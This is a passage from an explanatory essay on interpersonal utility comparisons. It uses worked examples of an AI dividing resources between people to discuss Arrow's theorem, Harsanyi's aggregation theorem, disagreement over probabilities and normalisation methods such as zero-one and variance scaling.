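The weakest premise concerns statements that no evidence could settle, which are meaningless in Arrow's version. The positivists held that only verifiable statements have meaning, and an old objection is that no observation could verify that rule itself. The rule would also exclude far more than the sceptics want. No observation of Ben proves that he feels anything, so the rule would make it meaningless to say that he does. Yet Robbins assumed that A and B both have satisfactions and denied only that we can compare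 their size.

Rejecting every comparison that choices cannot reveal would also rule out many comparisons within one person's life. Ana's ordinary choices cannot show whether money is worth more to her when she is ill than when she is well, yet few sceptics would call that question meaningless.

Sceptics can answer that Ana has access to her own feelings. Scarantino notes that Robbins counted introspection, along with observation, as a proper scientific test. Ana can feel what illness is like and compare it with health, whereas nobody can feel both Ana's pleasure and Ben's. This difference is real, but it supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because Ana has to rely on memory, and she has no memory of being a baby. If she was nevertheless in more pain with an ear infection at six months old than with a mild headache at thirty, then there can be a fact about which of two feelings is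 stronger even when nobody can compare them by introspection. Sceptics would need some other reason to deny that there are such facts about Ana and Ben.

Robbins's milder claim, that comparisons are value judgements, does not follow from their being untestable either. No evidence will ever settle whether the number of dinosaurs alive exactly 100 million years ago was even, but saying that it was even is not a value judgement. Robbins also argued that assumptions about other people's capacity for satisfaction are conventions, because they have varied widely between times and places. Beliefs about the distance to the stars have varied widely too, and that distance is not a convention. A better argument for his view is that evidence eventually settled the distance to the stars, whereas the visitor's claim about his caste may remain unsettled whatever evidence we collect.

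Sceptics sometimes draw support from the fact that modern theories of choice work without comparing people's utilities. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey explained in *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) why this proves little. Nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory depends on whether two people's utilities can be compared, so the theory gives us no way to discuss the question. The fact that it makes no such comparisons is therefore not evidence against them.

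### List's comparison with translation

List accepts much of what the sceptics say about evidence but rejects their conclusion. He separates two ideas that they tend to treat as one. Evidence *underdetermines* a theory if the theory is consistent with the evidence but does not follow from it, so that a rival theory could fit equally well. A question is *indeterminate* if the evidence underdetermines the answer and there is also no independent fact about which rival theory is true.

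A question can have an answer even if no evidence will ever settle it. If no evidence of a murder survives, two accounts of who did it may fit everything the police will ever know, but only one is true. Comparisons of utility could be similar. Either Ana or Ben may have enjoyed the opera more, even if the evidence never reveals which.

List's main argument is that we can compare people's utility even if there is no fact about how it compares. He takes the idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined translating an unknown language. A speaker says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears, and we translate it as "Rabbit!" But the speaker might mean "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", since those are present whenever a rabbit is. Any of these translations can fit everything the speaker does if we adjust our translations of the speaker's other sentences to match. Quine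 concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. The same applies between two speakers of English, since my neighbour's "rabbit" could also mean "undetached rabbit part".

Yet people translate all the time. They adopt a scheme that fits the evidence, favouring simpler schemes and long-standing conventions, and within that scheme it is clear whether two words mean the same. List thinks we can treat utility the same way. Many sets of utility scales fit the evidence, and once we adopt one, it is clear who gains more. We only need a non-arbitrary reason for choosing it, and he offers two.

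The first is to give certain situations a special moral status. We might decide that being deprived of all basic goods is equally bad for everyone, and that having as much as one could want is equally good for everyone. Combined with people's choices between gambles, these two fixed points let us compare both levels and units of utility between people. If we decide only that moving from deprivation to plenty is an equal gain for everyone, we can compare units but not levels. List allows the fixed points to differ between people, so someone who needs expensive medicine could have a different "deprivation" from someone who does not.

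The second is to assume a fixed link between utility and something we can observe, such as facial expressions or brain activity. List takes a pragmatist's view of this assumption. We treat equal readings as equal utilities because that is the simplest scheme, just as we assume our neighbour means the same thing by "rabbit" as we do, and we make an exception if we find evidence against it.

Neither of his reasons is purely empirical, and the first is openly a moral stipulation. He aims only to prove that comparisons are possible in principle, and leaves open which scheme we should use. This is a good reply to Arrow's claim that comparisons have no meaning, but it concedes a good deal to Robbins, who had already said that we could compare people by adopting a convention.

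### Is a convention enough for a machine?

The analogy with translation fails when someone acts on the result. Quine's rival translations all fit everything the speaker does, so a traveller who takes "Gavagai!" to mean "undetached rabbit part" will deal with the speaker as successfully as one who takes it to mean "Rabbit!" Rival utility scales also fit everything Ana and Ben do, but the choice of scale can decide who gets the money.

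Suppose an AI divides €100 between two people to maximise their total utility, and each person's utility rises with the logarithm of what they receive. If the AI assumes that they have equal capacities for happiness, it gives each of them €50. If it adopts the convention of Robbins's visitor, that the member of the higher caste has ten times the capacity of the other, it gives them about €91 and €9 respectively. Both conventions are consistent with everything the two people would ever choose, so we need a moral argument or evidence of the kind that biology provides to reject the visitor's.

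Even List's two reasons can lead to different decisions. Suppose an AI can offer one place on a course. On a scale from deprivation at 0 to plenty at 1, the course would raise Ana from 0.5 to 0.6 and Ben from 0.5 to 0.7. If the AI treats the distance from 0 to 1 as equal for everyone, it gives the place to Ben. But if the prospect of the course produces a reading of 12 in Ana and 6 in Ben, an AI that trusts the readings gives the place to Ana. The two methods cannot both be right, because the first assumes that the distance from deprivation to plenty is equal for everyone, while Ana gains more than Ben only if that distance is more than twice as great for her as for Ben.

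If there is a fact about how people's capacities for happiness compare, the convention that they are equal is a working guess, and the AI should look for evidence that would improve it. In the meantime, it would need to choose its unit of comparison carefully. Suppose it thinks Ben is equally likely to feel everything half as strongly as Ana or twice as strongly. On average, one of Ben's units is then worth 1.25 of Ana's, which favours Ben, but one of Ana's is also worth 1.25 of Ben's, which favours Ana. The AI can avoid this contradiction only by using a unit that belongs to neither of them, such as an amount of felt happiness. If such a unit exists, the AI can go on expecting equal capacities until it learns more about either person.

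If there is no fact about how one person's utility compares with another's, the AI has nothing to be uncertain about or to research. Any convention for comparing them is then purely a rule about how to treat people, and those people have as much claim to a say in it as in any other rule that decides who gets what.

Designers cannot escape the problem by forbidding the AI to compare. Binmore agrees with Harsanyi and others that if comparison were impossible, rational ethics would have little or no content. An AI that helped only when nobody would lose could seldom act, and it would favour people who are already doing well, for example by refusing to take a euro from a billionaire to feed a starving child.

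A convention is therefore unavoidable, but the AI can state it openly. Robbins wanted economists to preface their conclusions with "if equal capacity for satisfaction … be assumed", and designers could require the same of an AI. They could also require it to report how wrong the assumption would have to be to change its decision. Ben may accept losing to Ana if he learns that his feelings would have to be sixty times stronger than hers to reverse the result, but he has better grounds for complaint if 1.1 times would have been enough.

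## Which objectives need which comparisons

Designers who want to state openly how their AI compares people have to know which comparisons its objective requires. An AI could try to maximise total utility, make the worst-off person as well off as possible, or do what most people want, and each of these objectives uses different information about people.

An invariance test shows which comparisons an objective needs. Suppose two sets of numbers represent everything we know about people's utilities equally well. The AI should make the same choice with either set, because any difference would come only from how we wrote the numbers down. List calls two such sets "informationally equivalent", and counts a comparison between people as meaningful only if it is the same in all equivalent sets.

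Which sets of numbers are equivalent depends on what we know. If we know only how each person ranks the options, we can change their numbers in any way that keeps the order. If we also know their choices between gambles, we can only multiply each person's numbers by a positive number and add a constant, though both can differ from person to person. If we also know that everyone's units are equal, we have to multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive number, but we can still add a different constant for each person. Knowing more about how people compare leaves fewer changes we can make, so more objectives pass the test.

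### Four objectives and two changes of scale

Suppose an AI must choose between three options that affect Ana, Ben and their neighbour Carla.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Carla | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 11 | 1 | 7 | 19 | 1 | 77 |
| y | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 3 | 162 |
| z | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 4 | 80 |

An AI that maximises the sum of people's utilities chooses x. An AI that follows maximin, which makes the lowest utility as high as possible, chooses z. An AI that maximises the Nash product, which is people's utilities multiplied together, chooses y. Option x wins a majority vote because Ana and Carla both prefer it to the other options.

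We now change only Ben's scale, first by doubling his numbers and then, starting again from the original table, by adding 10 to each. His preferences stay the same.

| Objective | Original choice | Ben's numbers doubled | 10 added to Ben's numbers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | x | y | x | A common unit |
| Maximin | z | y | x | Comparable levels |
| Nash product | y | y | x | A zero point for each person |
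| Majority vote | x | x | x | Only each person's ranking |

Maximin fails both tests because it depends on who is worst off, and either change can move Ben past Carla or Ana. Maximin does not depend on the size of anyone's gain. If we replace all nine numbers with their square roots, the lowest number in each row stays the lowest and z is still best under maximin, but y now has a higher sum than x (7.2 against 7.0).

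Maximin is best known from the work of the philosopher John Rawls. Harsanyi notes that Rawls seemed at first to identify the worst-off people by their utility, but later identified them by their share of "primary goods", such as income and rights. Incomes are much easier to compare than feelings, though a disabled person may need more income to live equally well.

Harsanyi points out that when utility scales are built from gambles, comparisons of levels also determine comparisons of gains, so trusting the first more than the second is not a good reason for designers to choose maximin. Suppose Ana at home is exactly as well off as Ben at the opera, and Ana at the beach is exactly as well off as Ben at a football match. Then Ana gains as much by going from home to the beach as Ben does by going from the opera to the match. This equality fixes the ratio between their units, so anyone who can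 apply maximin to such scales could also add them up.

The Nash product needs no common unit, because doubling Ben's numbers doubles every product without changing their order. But it does need a meaningful zero for each person, such as how well off they would be if the AI did nothing. The choice of zero affects how much Ben's gain counts. Going from 1 to 3 triples his utility, but if his zero were set 10 points lower, the same gain would take him from 11 to 13, an increase of less than a fifth. The rule also makes sense only if everyone is above zero, since two people below zero would have a positive product.

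Majority voting passes every test because it uses only each person's ranking of the options. Option x would therefore win even if it left Ben in agony and made Ana and Carla only slightly better off.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose Ana ranks the options x, y, z, Ben ranks them y, z, x, and Carla ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Whichever option the AI chooses, a majority would prefer another.

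In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting methods cannot avoid such trouble without giving up something else. If there are at least three options and the method uses only people's rankings, it cannot always produce a consistent overall ranking and also meet these four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual utilities.
- If everyone is better off with one option than with another, it ranks that option higher.
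- Its ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- No single person's strict preferences always decide the overall ranking.

Knowing people's choices between gambles does not help. Under the third condition, the AI can use only each person's two numbers when it compares x with y. Ana's are 11 and 9, but we can rescale them to 1 and 0, or to 1,000 and 0, without changing any of her preferences. The AI can therefore learn from them only that she prefers x to y, which it already knew from her ranking.

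The sum of utilities meets all four conditions: it ranks every set of options, it rises when everyone gains, its ranking of x and y doesn't depend on z, and a large enough gain to others can outweigh any one person's loss. It also passes the invariance test if everyone's units are comparable. Reviewing results by Sen and others, List reports that methods meeting all four conditions exist exactly when we can make at least one kind of comparison between people, whether of levels, of units, or of who is above and below zero.

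However, a method can meet Arrow's conditions and still be bad. Suppose an AI ranks options by how many people they leave above zero, and settles ties by asking Ana. This method meets all four conditions, including the ban on a dictator, because Ana's preference is overridden whenever the numbers differ. But it would let someone sink from just below zero into misery if Ana slightly preferred it. So Arrow's theorem gives designers a reason to compare people's utilities, but not to add them up.

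### Harsanyi's argument for adding

John Harsanyi offered such a reason in 1955. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his aggregation theorem with three conditions:

- The ranking of gambles as better or worse overall meets the conditions of expected utility theory, such as those of von Neumann and Morgenstern.
- The ranking of gambles as better or worse for each person meets them too.
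- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Economists call the third condition the Pareto principle. If all three hold, we can rank gambles overall by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities.

To see why, suppose a choice affects only Ana and Ben. By the Pareto principle, two gambles that are equally good for each of them are equally good overall, so the overall value of a gamble depends only on their two expected utilities. A fair coin toss between an option that gives Ana a utility of 10 and Ben 0 and an option that gives Ana 0 and Ben 6 has expected utilities of 5 and 3, so it is as good as giving them 5 and 3 for certain. The overall ranking also follows expected utility, so the value of the toss must lie halfway between the values of the two options.

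The same reasoning applies to any two options and any odds. Overall value must therefore change at a constant rate along a straight line between any two pairs of utilities, which is true only of a formula like this:

W = w_Ana × u_Ana + w_Ben × u_Ben + constant

The Pareto principle makes both weights positive, since a gain for either person alone has to count as an improvement. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Claude d'Aspremont and Mongin use this kind of argument to prove a version of the theorem.

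The Nash product and maximin do not fit the formula. In the coin toss, each of the two options has a product of 0 and a lowest utility of 0. When Ana gets 5 and Ben gets 3 for certain, the product is 15 and the lowest utility is 3. An AI that used either rule would have to break one of Harsanyi's conditions.

That may not count against those rules, because the first condition is open to doubt. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected that if Ana and Ben have equal claims to something that only one of them can have, tossing a coin seems better than giving it to Ana. Harsanyi's conditions imply that if giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben, the toss is just as good as either. A defender can reply that being passed over without a chance is itself bad for Ben, so we described the outcomes wrongly. Savage answered Aumann in the same way, and the reply has a similar drawback here,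 because we learn less from the theorem if we can redescribe the outcomes whenever we dislike its result.

### The weights stay open

Multiplying Ben's scale has the same effect as multiplying his weight, so we can always write Harsanyi's total without explicit weights by building them into the scales. The theorem is compatible with an AI that gives Ana's utility a thousand times the weight of Ben's, since that AI would still rank an option higher if it were better for both. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* form of utilitarianism.

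In some groups, the ranking does not determine the weights even after we have chosen the scales. If Ana's and Ben's utilities always rise and fall together by equal amounts, weights of 1 and 1 give the same ranking as 0.1 and 1.9. D'Aspremont and Mongin explain that the weights are unique if each person has a preference between some two gambles that everyone else is indifferent between. But an AI that knows the weights for a given ranking still cannot infer from them which ranking it ought to have.

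D'Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights by adding anonymity, a condition under which swapping people's utilities makes no difference. Giving Ana 10 and Ben 0 is then exactly as good as giving Ana 0 and Ben 10. This naturally expresses impartiality if Ana's 10 and Ben's 10 stand for the same amount. If someone has doubled Ben's scale, anonymity treats one of Ana's original units as equal to half of one of his. Anonymity can therefore make an AI impartial between people only if their units are comparable.

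### Does the sum measure wellbeing?

Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers built from people's preferences between gambles. Like Arrow, Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark doubted that these numbers measure how well off people are. This further objection would remain even if Ana and Ben had the same scale.

Suppose one option gives Ana a wellbeing of 16 and Ben 0, and another gives Ana 9 and Ben 4. The first option produces more total wellbeing, 16 compared with 13. But if each person's gamble-based utility is the square root of their wellbeing, the second produces a higher sum of utilities, 5 compared with 4. An AI following Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights would choose the second option, while a utilitarian who wanted the greatest total wellbeing would choose the first.

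Harsanyi did not see what Sen was asking for. He replied that if we use these numbers to represent people's interests when we choose policies, refusing to call them welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen thought that our views about the size of welfare gains come from introspection, not from gambles.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "wellbeing" had no exact scale before him, so he could not have got the scale wrong. She compares the word to "big". A cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide if its sides are twice as long, but not if it has twice the volume. Our ordinary use of "big" settles which of two cubes is bigger, but not which of these meanings "twice as big" has. Greaves tentatively concludes that early utilitarians similarly used "wellbeing" without settling how much better one life was than another. Harsanyi gave the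 word a more precise meaning that fitted its earlier use, then argued that utilitarianism in this sense was true.

Greaves also considers other ways to define the size of a change in happiness. If happiness comes in distinct steps, we could count the steps between two states. Or we could use whatever in the brain determines happiness, such as how often certain neurons fire. But nothing guarantees that equal numbers of steps or firings matter equally to a person. A scale built from gambles does reflect how much a change matters, because it is based on which risks are worth taking for that change.

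This is a good defence of Harsanyi's use of the word, but it helps less if an AI's designers mean felt happiness. Kahneman and colleagues' theory measures felt happiness by weighing intensity against duration, without gambles. Someone who accepts that theory has a definite quantity in mind and can ask, as Sen did, whether Harsanyi's sum measures it.

The answer affects what an AI should do even for one person. Suppose Ana can choose between a certain happiness of 4 and an even chance of 9 or 0, and her utility is again the square root of her happiness. She prefers the certain option, because its utility is 2 and the gamble's expected utility is only 1.5. But the gamble's expected happiness is 4.5, so an AI that maximised happiness would take it for her, against her wishes and without benefiting anyone else. A defender of felt happiness can say that the gamble is better for Ana whatever she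 prefers, in which case Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up happiness itself. Designers who think Ana should decide which risks to take with her own life must give up maximising happiness.

### A duel that both men want

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show what can go wrong when people disagree. Two gentlemen are due to fight a duel, and either can back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 for him, so both want to fight.

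By the Pareto principle, the duel is therefore better than no duel. But one man will win and the other will die, so their utilities will sum to 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins. An AI that adds up utilities using any single forecast will try to stop the duel, even though both men prefer to go ahead.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such agreement "spurious" because the men agree on what to do but not on why. He argues that a shared preference has force for society only if people also share their reasons for it. The problem arises even if each man reasons well from what he believes.

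Gilboa and colleagues propose applying the Pareto principle only to gambles on which everyone agrees about the probabilities. They prove that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities a weighted average of people's probabilities. With equal weights, an AI would give each dueller a 50 per cent chance of winning and would count the duel as worse than no duel. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that it should be forbidden. A designer could still think that adults may risk their own lives.

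Averaging people's beliefs makes sense if the AI has no evidence that they lack. But if Ana and Ben both think a drug has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, any weighted average of their beliefs is also 1 per cent, even if the AI has seen a trial in which the drug harmed 20 per cent of patients. To protect them, an AI with better evidence would have to break even the restricted Pareto principle.

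Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a less demanding alternative in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Besides unanimous preference, they require that some shared belief could justify the choice for everyone. If Ana swaps her football ticket for Ben's opera ticket, the swap passes because it depends on their different tastes. The duel fails because each man would need a chance of winning above five-sixths, and under any shared belief their chances cannot add up to more than one.

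Shared beliefs may not be enough if they are vague. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. It shows that a version of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting everyone's tastes, even when everyone has the same range.

Letting utility depend on the state of the world seems to remove the conflict. Ana's bets could not show whether she thought illness likely or valued money more when ill, and the duellers' willingness to fight is ambiguous in the same way. We can say that each man thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and assigns a utility of 1.7 to winning and −1.5 to losing. His expected utility for the duel is still 0.5 × 1.7 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.1. The two men now have the same beliefs, and their utilities sum to 0.2 whoever wins, so an AI that adds them up will recommend the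 duel.

Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, proves that the conflict disappears in general if utilities can vary with the state without restriction. But then we can no longer claim to know what the duellers believe. Mongin then adds hypothetical preferences, which, like Karni and Schmeidler's, separate beliefs from utilities. The conflict returns, though he needs stronger technical assumptions and proves it only for some of the states. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* similarly finds that, once we can identify two people's beliefs, there is generally no compromise between the two people that respects their shared preferences and follows expected utility theory.

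An AI that knows only what people choose can treat the duellers as fearless. If it learns that they are overconfident, it has to decide whether to respect their agreement or the interests they would have if they knew the odds.

### When comparisons are only approximate

Summing utilities requires a common unit, but not always an exact one. As Pivato recounts, Sen suggested in 1970 that we allow a range of weights for each person and call one option better only if its total is higher for every choice of weights within those ranges. Sen asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. If Nero gained 1,000 units and half a million Romans lost 10 each, one of his units would have to be worth more than 5,000 of theirs for his gain to outweigh their losses.

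Suppose a unit of Ben's utility is worth between half and twice as much as a unit of Ana's, and an AI can either raise Ana's utility by 10 units or help Ben.

| Ben's gain | Its value in Ana's units | What the AI can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 to 8 | Helping Ana is better |
| 6 | 3 to 12 | Neither is better for every weight |
| 21 | 10.5 to 42 | Helping Ben is better |

The Pareto principle alone could not settle any of these cases, since one person always loses. With the range of weights, the AI can decide whenever Ben's gain is below 5 or above 20. Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to move money from the very rich to the very poor, or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

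Using a range of possible weights for each person can be too cautious when many people are involved. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 people a gain of 6 each and another 1,000 people a loss of 4 each, and everyone's weight is between 0.5 and 2. The gains could be worth as little as 3,000 and the losses as much as 8,000, so the AI could not call the policy better. But these totals require every winner to have the lowest weight and every loser the highest. If the weights reflect real differences in how strongly people feel, and these are unrelated to who wins and who loses, the differences will nearly average out and the policy will almost certainly be better. If the weights are only conventions, this argument from probability does not apply, although it would be hard to defend a convention that counted every loser four times as much as every winner.

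### What to do when neither option is better

An AI should not treat an undecided case as a tie. If giving Ana 10 were exactly as good as giving Ben 6, then giving Ana 11 would have to be better than giving Ben 6. But it is not better, because Ben's gain could still be worth 12 on Ana's scale.

If the AI mistakes undecided cases for ties, it can end up with a worse plan than it started with. Suppose it plans to give Ana 11, switches to giving Ben 6 because neither plan is better, and then switches to giving Ana 10 for the same reason. Ana gets 1 less than under the original plan, and Ben gains nothing. The AI can prevent this by remembering the plans it has given up and refusing to switch to any plan that is worse than one of them for every weight.

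It can also look for a compromise. An option that gives Ana 9 and Ben 3 is better than giving Ana 10 and Ben nothing, because Ana loses 1 and Ben's gain of 3 is worth at least 1.5 on her scale. It is also better than giving Ben 6 and Ana nothing, because Ana gains 9 and Ben's loss of 3 is worth at most 6 on her scale. If no such option exists, more evidence may narrow the range of weights enough to decide.

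If the case is still undecided, the AI could ask. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model an AI assistant that learns what a person wants and can hand decisions back to them. They prove that if the person does not always choose rationally, the assistant must track its uncertainty about the person's utilities to stay under their supervision. They also show that people forced to choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational to the assistant, because they may choose differently each time. An assistant should therefore let people answer that they cannot compare two options.

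However, their assistant has only one person to consult. If an AI cannot decide whether to help Ana or Ben and lets Ana choose, Ana will probably get the help. Leaving things as they are would not be neutral either. The AI could draw lots, or refer the case to a body that both of them accept, such as an elected council. Either method would settle the matter without the AI claiming to know whose gain was larger, and Ana and Ben could agree on it before they knew which of them it would favour.

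## Putting preferences on a common scale

An AI would rarely have to draw lots or refer a case to a council if it knew how many units of Ben's utility equal one of Ana's. Preferences alone do not determine this ratio, so philosophers and economists have tried to construct it. They have rescaled each person's preferences by a fixed rule, counted the smallest differences people can notice, asked people to compare being one person with being another, and used money as a measure.

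### Zero-one and variance normalisation

A normalisation is a rule that fixes the zero and the unit of each person's scale so that we can add up the numbers. Zero-one normalisation sets each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1, so going from worst to best counts equally for everyone. Each person's choices between gambles determine where their other options fall between 0 and 1.

Variance normalisation gives everyone's scale the same spread instead. The variance of a person's utilities is the average squared distance between each utility and their mean. Dividing each utility by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives every person's utilities a variance of 1.

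Suppose an AI must choose between four options, and Ana's and Ben's utilities already run from 0 to 1.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Zero-one total | Total after dividing by standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 |
| y | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero-one normalisation favours y over x by 1.1 to 1.0. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.42 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. This multiplies her utilities by about 2.4 and his by 2, so x beats y by 0.14. Ben's utilities are as spread out as they can be on a scale from 0 to 1, with half at the top and half at the bottom. Ana likes only one option much and rates the others about equally low, so her spread is smaller and her multiplier is larger.

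Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that zero-one normalisation has no special claim to fairness, because other rules are just as symmetrical. One such rule sets each person's worst option at 0 and makes their utilities for all the options add up to 1. This rule divides Ana's numbers by 1.1 and Ben's by 2, so x beats y by 0.91 to 0.59.

### Giving everyone an equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that some rules are fairer than others. They write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and has to weigh theories that use different units, but they think their arguments also apply to comparing people. They believe a good normalisation gives everyone an equal say.

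Sen's rule fails this test. Suppose Ana hates one of four options and likes the other three equally, while Ben likes one and dislikes the other three equally. Their preferences are mirror images, so neither should have more influence. But Ana's utilities before rescaling are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3, while Ben's add up to 1. Sen's rule therefore gives Ben's one strong preference three times the weight of Ana's.

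Zero-one normalisation treats people with mirror-image preferences alike, but it favours people who judge everything as either acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose Ben judges this way and thinks Sunday shopping unacceptable. Ana reserves the ends of her scale for bliss and torture, and Sunday shopping matters to her only a thousandth as much as the difference between them. If the scales cover everything that could happen, a ban moves Ben's utility from 0 to 1 and changes Ana's by 0.001, so he could outvote hundreds of people like her. Variance normalisation reduces Ben's advantage because his utilities have a large spread.

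Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two arguments for variance normalisation in particular. In the first, they measure people's influence by how far their utilities are from being all equal, because someone who gives every option the same utility has no influence on the choice. If we treat Ana's four utilities as the coordinates of a point, the nearest point with four equal coordinates is (0.275, 0.275, 0.275, 0.275), and the straight-line distance to it is exactly twice her standard deviation. The same is true of Ben, so giving them equal standard deviations gives them equal influence by this measure.

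This result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we instead measure it by the largest gap between matching coordinates, the same argument supports zero-one normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the straight-line measure is not obviously correct.

Their other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that a person's vote decides an election. Ana cares about how often she gets her way and how much she gains when she does. Variance normalisation is the only method that gives everyone the same expected gain from a small increase in their weight, if gains are measured on the normalised scales themselves. Equalising only the chance of being decisive leads to a different rule, based on the average difference between two options.

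These arguments are about influence, and a fair share of influence may not reflect how much people stand to gain. If Ana feels everything twice as strongly as Ben, variance normalisation removes that difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognise that normalisation could have any of three aims: to discover how utilities actually compare, to share influence fairly however they compare, or to provide a scale if there is no fact about how they compare. They disagree about whether giving people an equal say has any bearing on the first aim. An AI told to maximise felt happiness has to discover how utilities actually compare, so it would need some further reason to think that people with equal spreads of utility have equal capacities for happiness.

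### Which options should count

Normalised scales depend on the list of options, so adding an option that would be terrible for one person can remove nearly all her influence over the choice between the others. Suppose someone adds option v, demolishing Ana's house. Nobody would choose it, and it has a utility of −9 on Ana's original scale and 0 on Ben's. Ana's zero-one scale now runs from v to x, so her preference for x over y counts for only 0.09 instead of 0.9. Under variance normalisation, her standard deviation rises from 0.42 to 3.7. Her preference for x over y then counts for 0.24, while Ben's opposite preference counts for about 2, so the AI switches from x to y.

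This breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on people's utilities for those two. People can also exploit the list by lying. In the original example, Ben likes y and z equally. If he pretends z is worthless, the standard deviation of his stated utilities falls from 0.5 to 0.43, his remaining preference for y counts for more, and y beats x by 2.55 to 2.38. The online essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is open to both problems unless it makes someone a dictator.

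One remedy is to normalise over everything that could happen instead of over the options in a single decision. The demolition of Ana's house would then be on the list from the start, so nobody could add it to reduce her influence. This also allows some decisions to matter more to one person than to another. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) gives the example of Kate, who cares far more than John about which flavour of ice cream they buy. If we normalise over the flavours alone, we have to treat the choice as mattering equally to both.

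But listing everything that could happen is hard. Variance also depends on how finely we divide the options. Suppose we split x in the original example into two versions that differ only in the colour of the paperwork. The standard deviations become 0.47 for Ana and 0.49 for Ben, and y beats x. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would prevent this by weighting each option by its probability, judged before any evidence comes in, so that the two versions of x would together have the same weight as the original. They grant that we would often have very little idea where an option lies on such a scale, but say they are defining the right choice, not offering a practical method. The designers of an AI need a practical method too, and they would have to choose the probabilities themselves.

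### Hausman's argument against preference satisfaction

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks zero-one normalisation follows from the idea of satisfying preferences, whether or not it is fair. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses this claim to attack the view that a person's wellbeing consists in having their preferences satisfied:

1. The only way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied is zero-one normalisation.
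2. Zero-one normalisation is unfair.
3. If an account of wellbeing does not allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, we should reject it.

Most of the paper defends the first premise. If we know only how Ana and Ben rank things, we can't compare them by counting how many alternatives each ranks above and below their present situation, because we can divide alternatives as finely as we like, and there are infinitely many once we include gambles. If we also know how they choose between gambles, we can measure distances on each person's scale. But these distances don't let us compare Ana and Ben if the scales have no top or bottom, because each scale then extends infinitely far above and below the person's present situation.

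Suppose instead that both scales have a top and a bottom. At the bottom, none of Ana's or Ben's preferences are satisfied, so Hausman sees nothing that one of them could have more of. He gives a separate argument that they are equally well off, which also covers the top. Suppose both are at the top, but Ana is better off. If her preferences change to match Ben's and she stays at the top, they are as fully satisfied as before, so her wellbeing should not change. But she is now exactly like Ben, so she must be only as well off as he is, which means that her wellbeing has fallen.

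Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived of, not just the options on offer. A billionaire who dreams of owning a planet may be only halfway up the scale, while someone who has never imagined more than regular meals and a dry roof may be near the top with both. The rule then has the strange result that the billionaire is worse off. Hausman accepts that people who are good at imagining bliss will come out worse off, and blames the preference view.

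Ruth Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the first premise fail, and that the third premise, if true, could also be used against other plausible accounts of the good. Felt happiness might be one of these. If Jevons was right that we could never discover whose feelings are stronger, that account would not give acceptable comparisons either.

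The first premise is also open to doubt because a full cup holds less water than a full bucket, and Ana may likewise want things more than Ben does. Hausman would say that this brings in something besides the satisfaction of preferences. But we ordinarily say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does, and a defender of the preference view can treat such differences in strength as facts about the preferences themselves. Hausman's argument does show that a person's ranking and choices between gambles are a poor basis for this reply, since they contain no information about who wants things more.

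Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also reject the first premise, because variance normalisation uses only people's preferences and a list of weighted options. Hausman can answer that their method makes some fully satisfied people better off than others. In the original example, the normalised distance from worst to best is 2.4 for Ana and 2 for Ben. This difference matters if the numbers measure satisfaction, but not if designers use them only to divide influence between people.

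### Counting just noticeable differences

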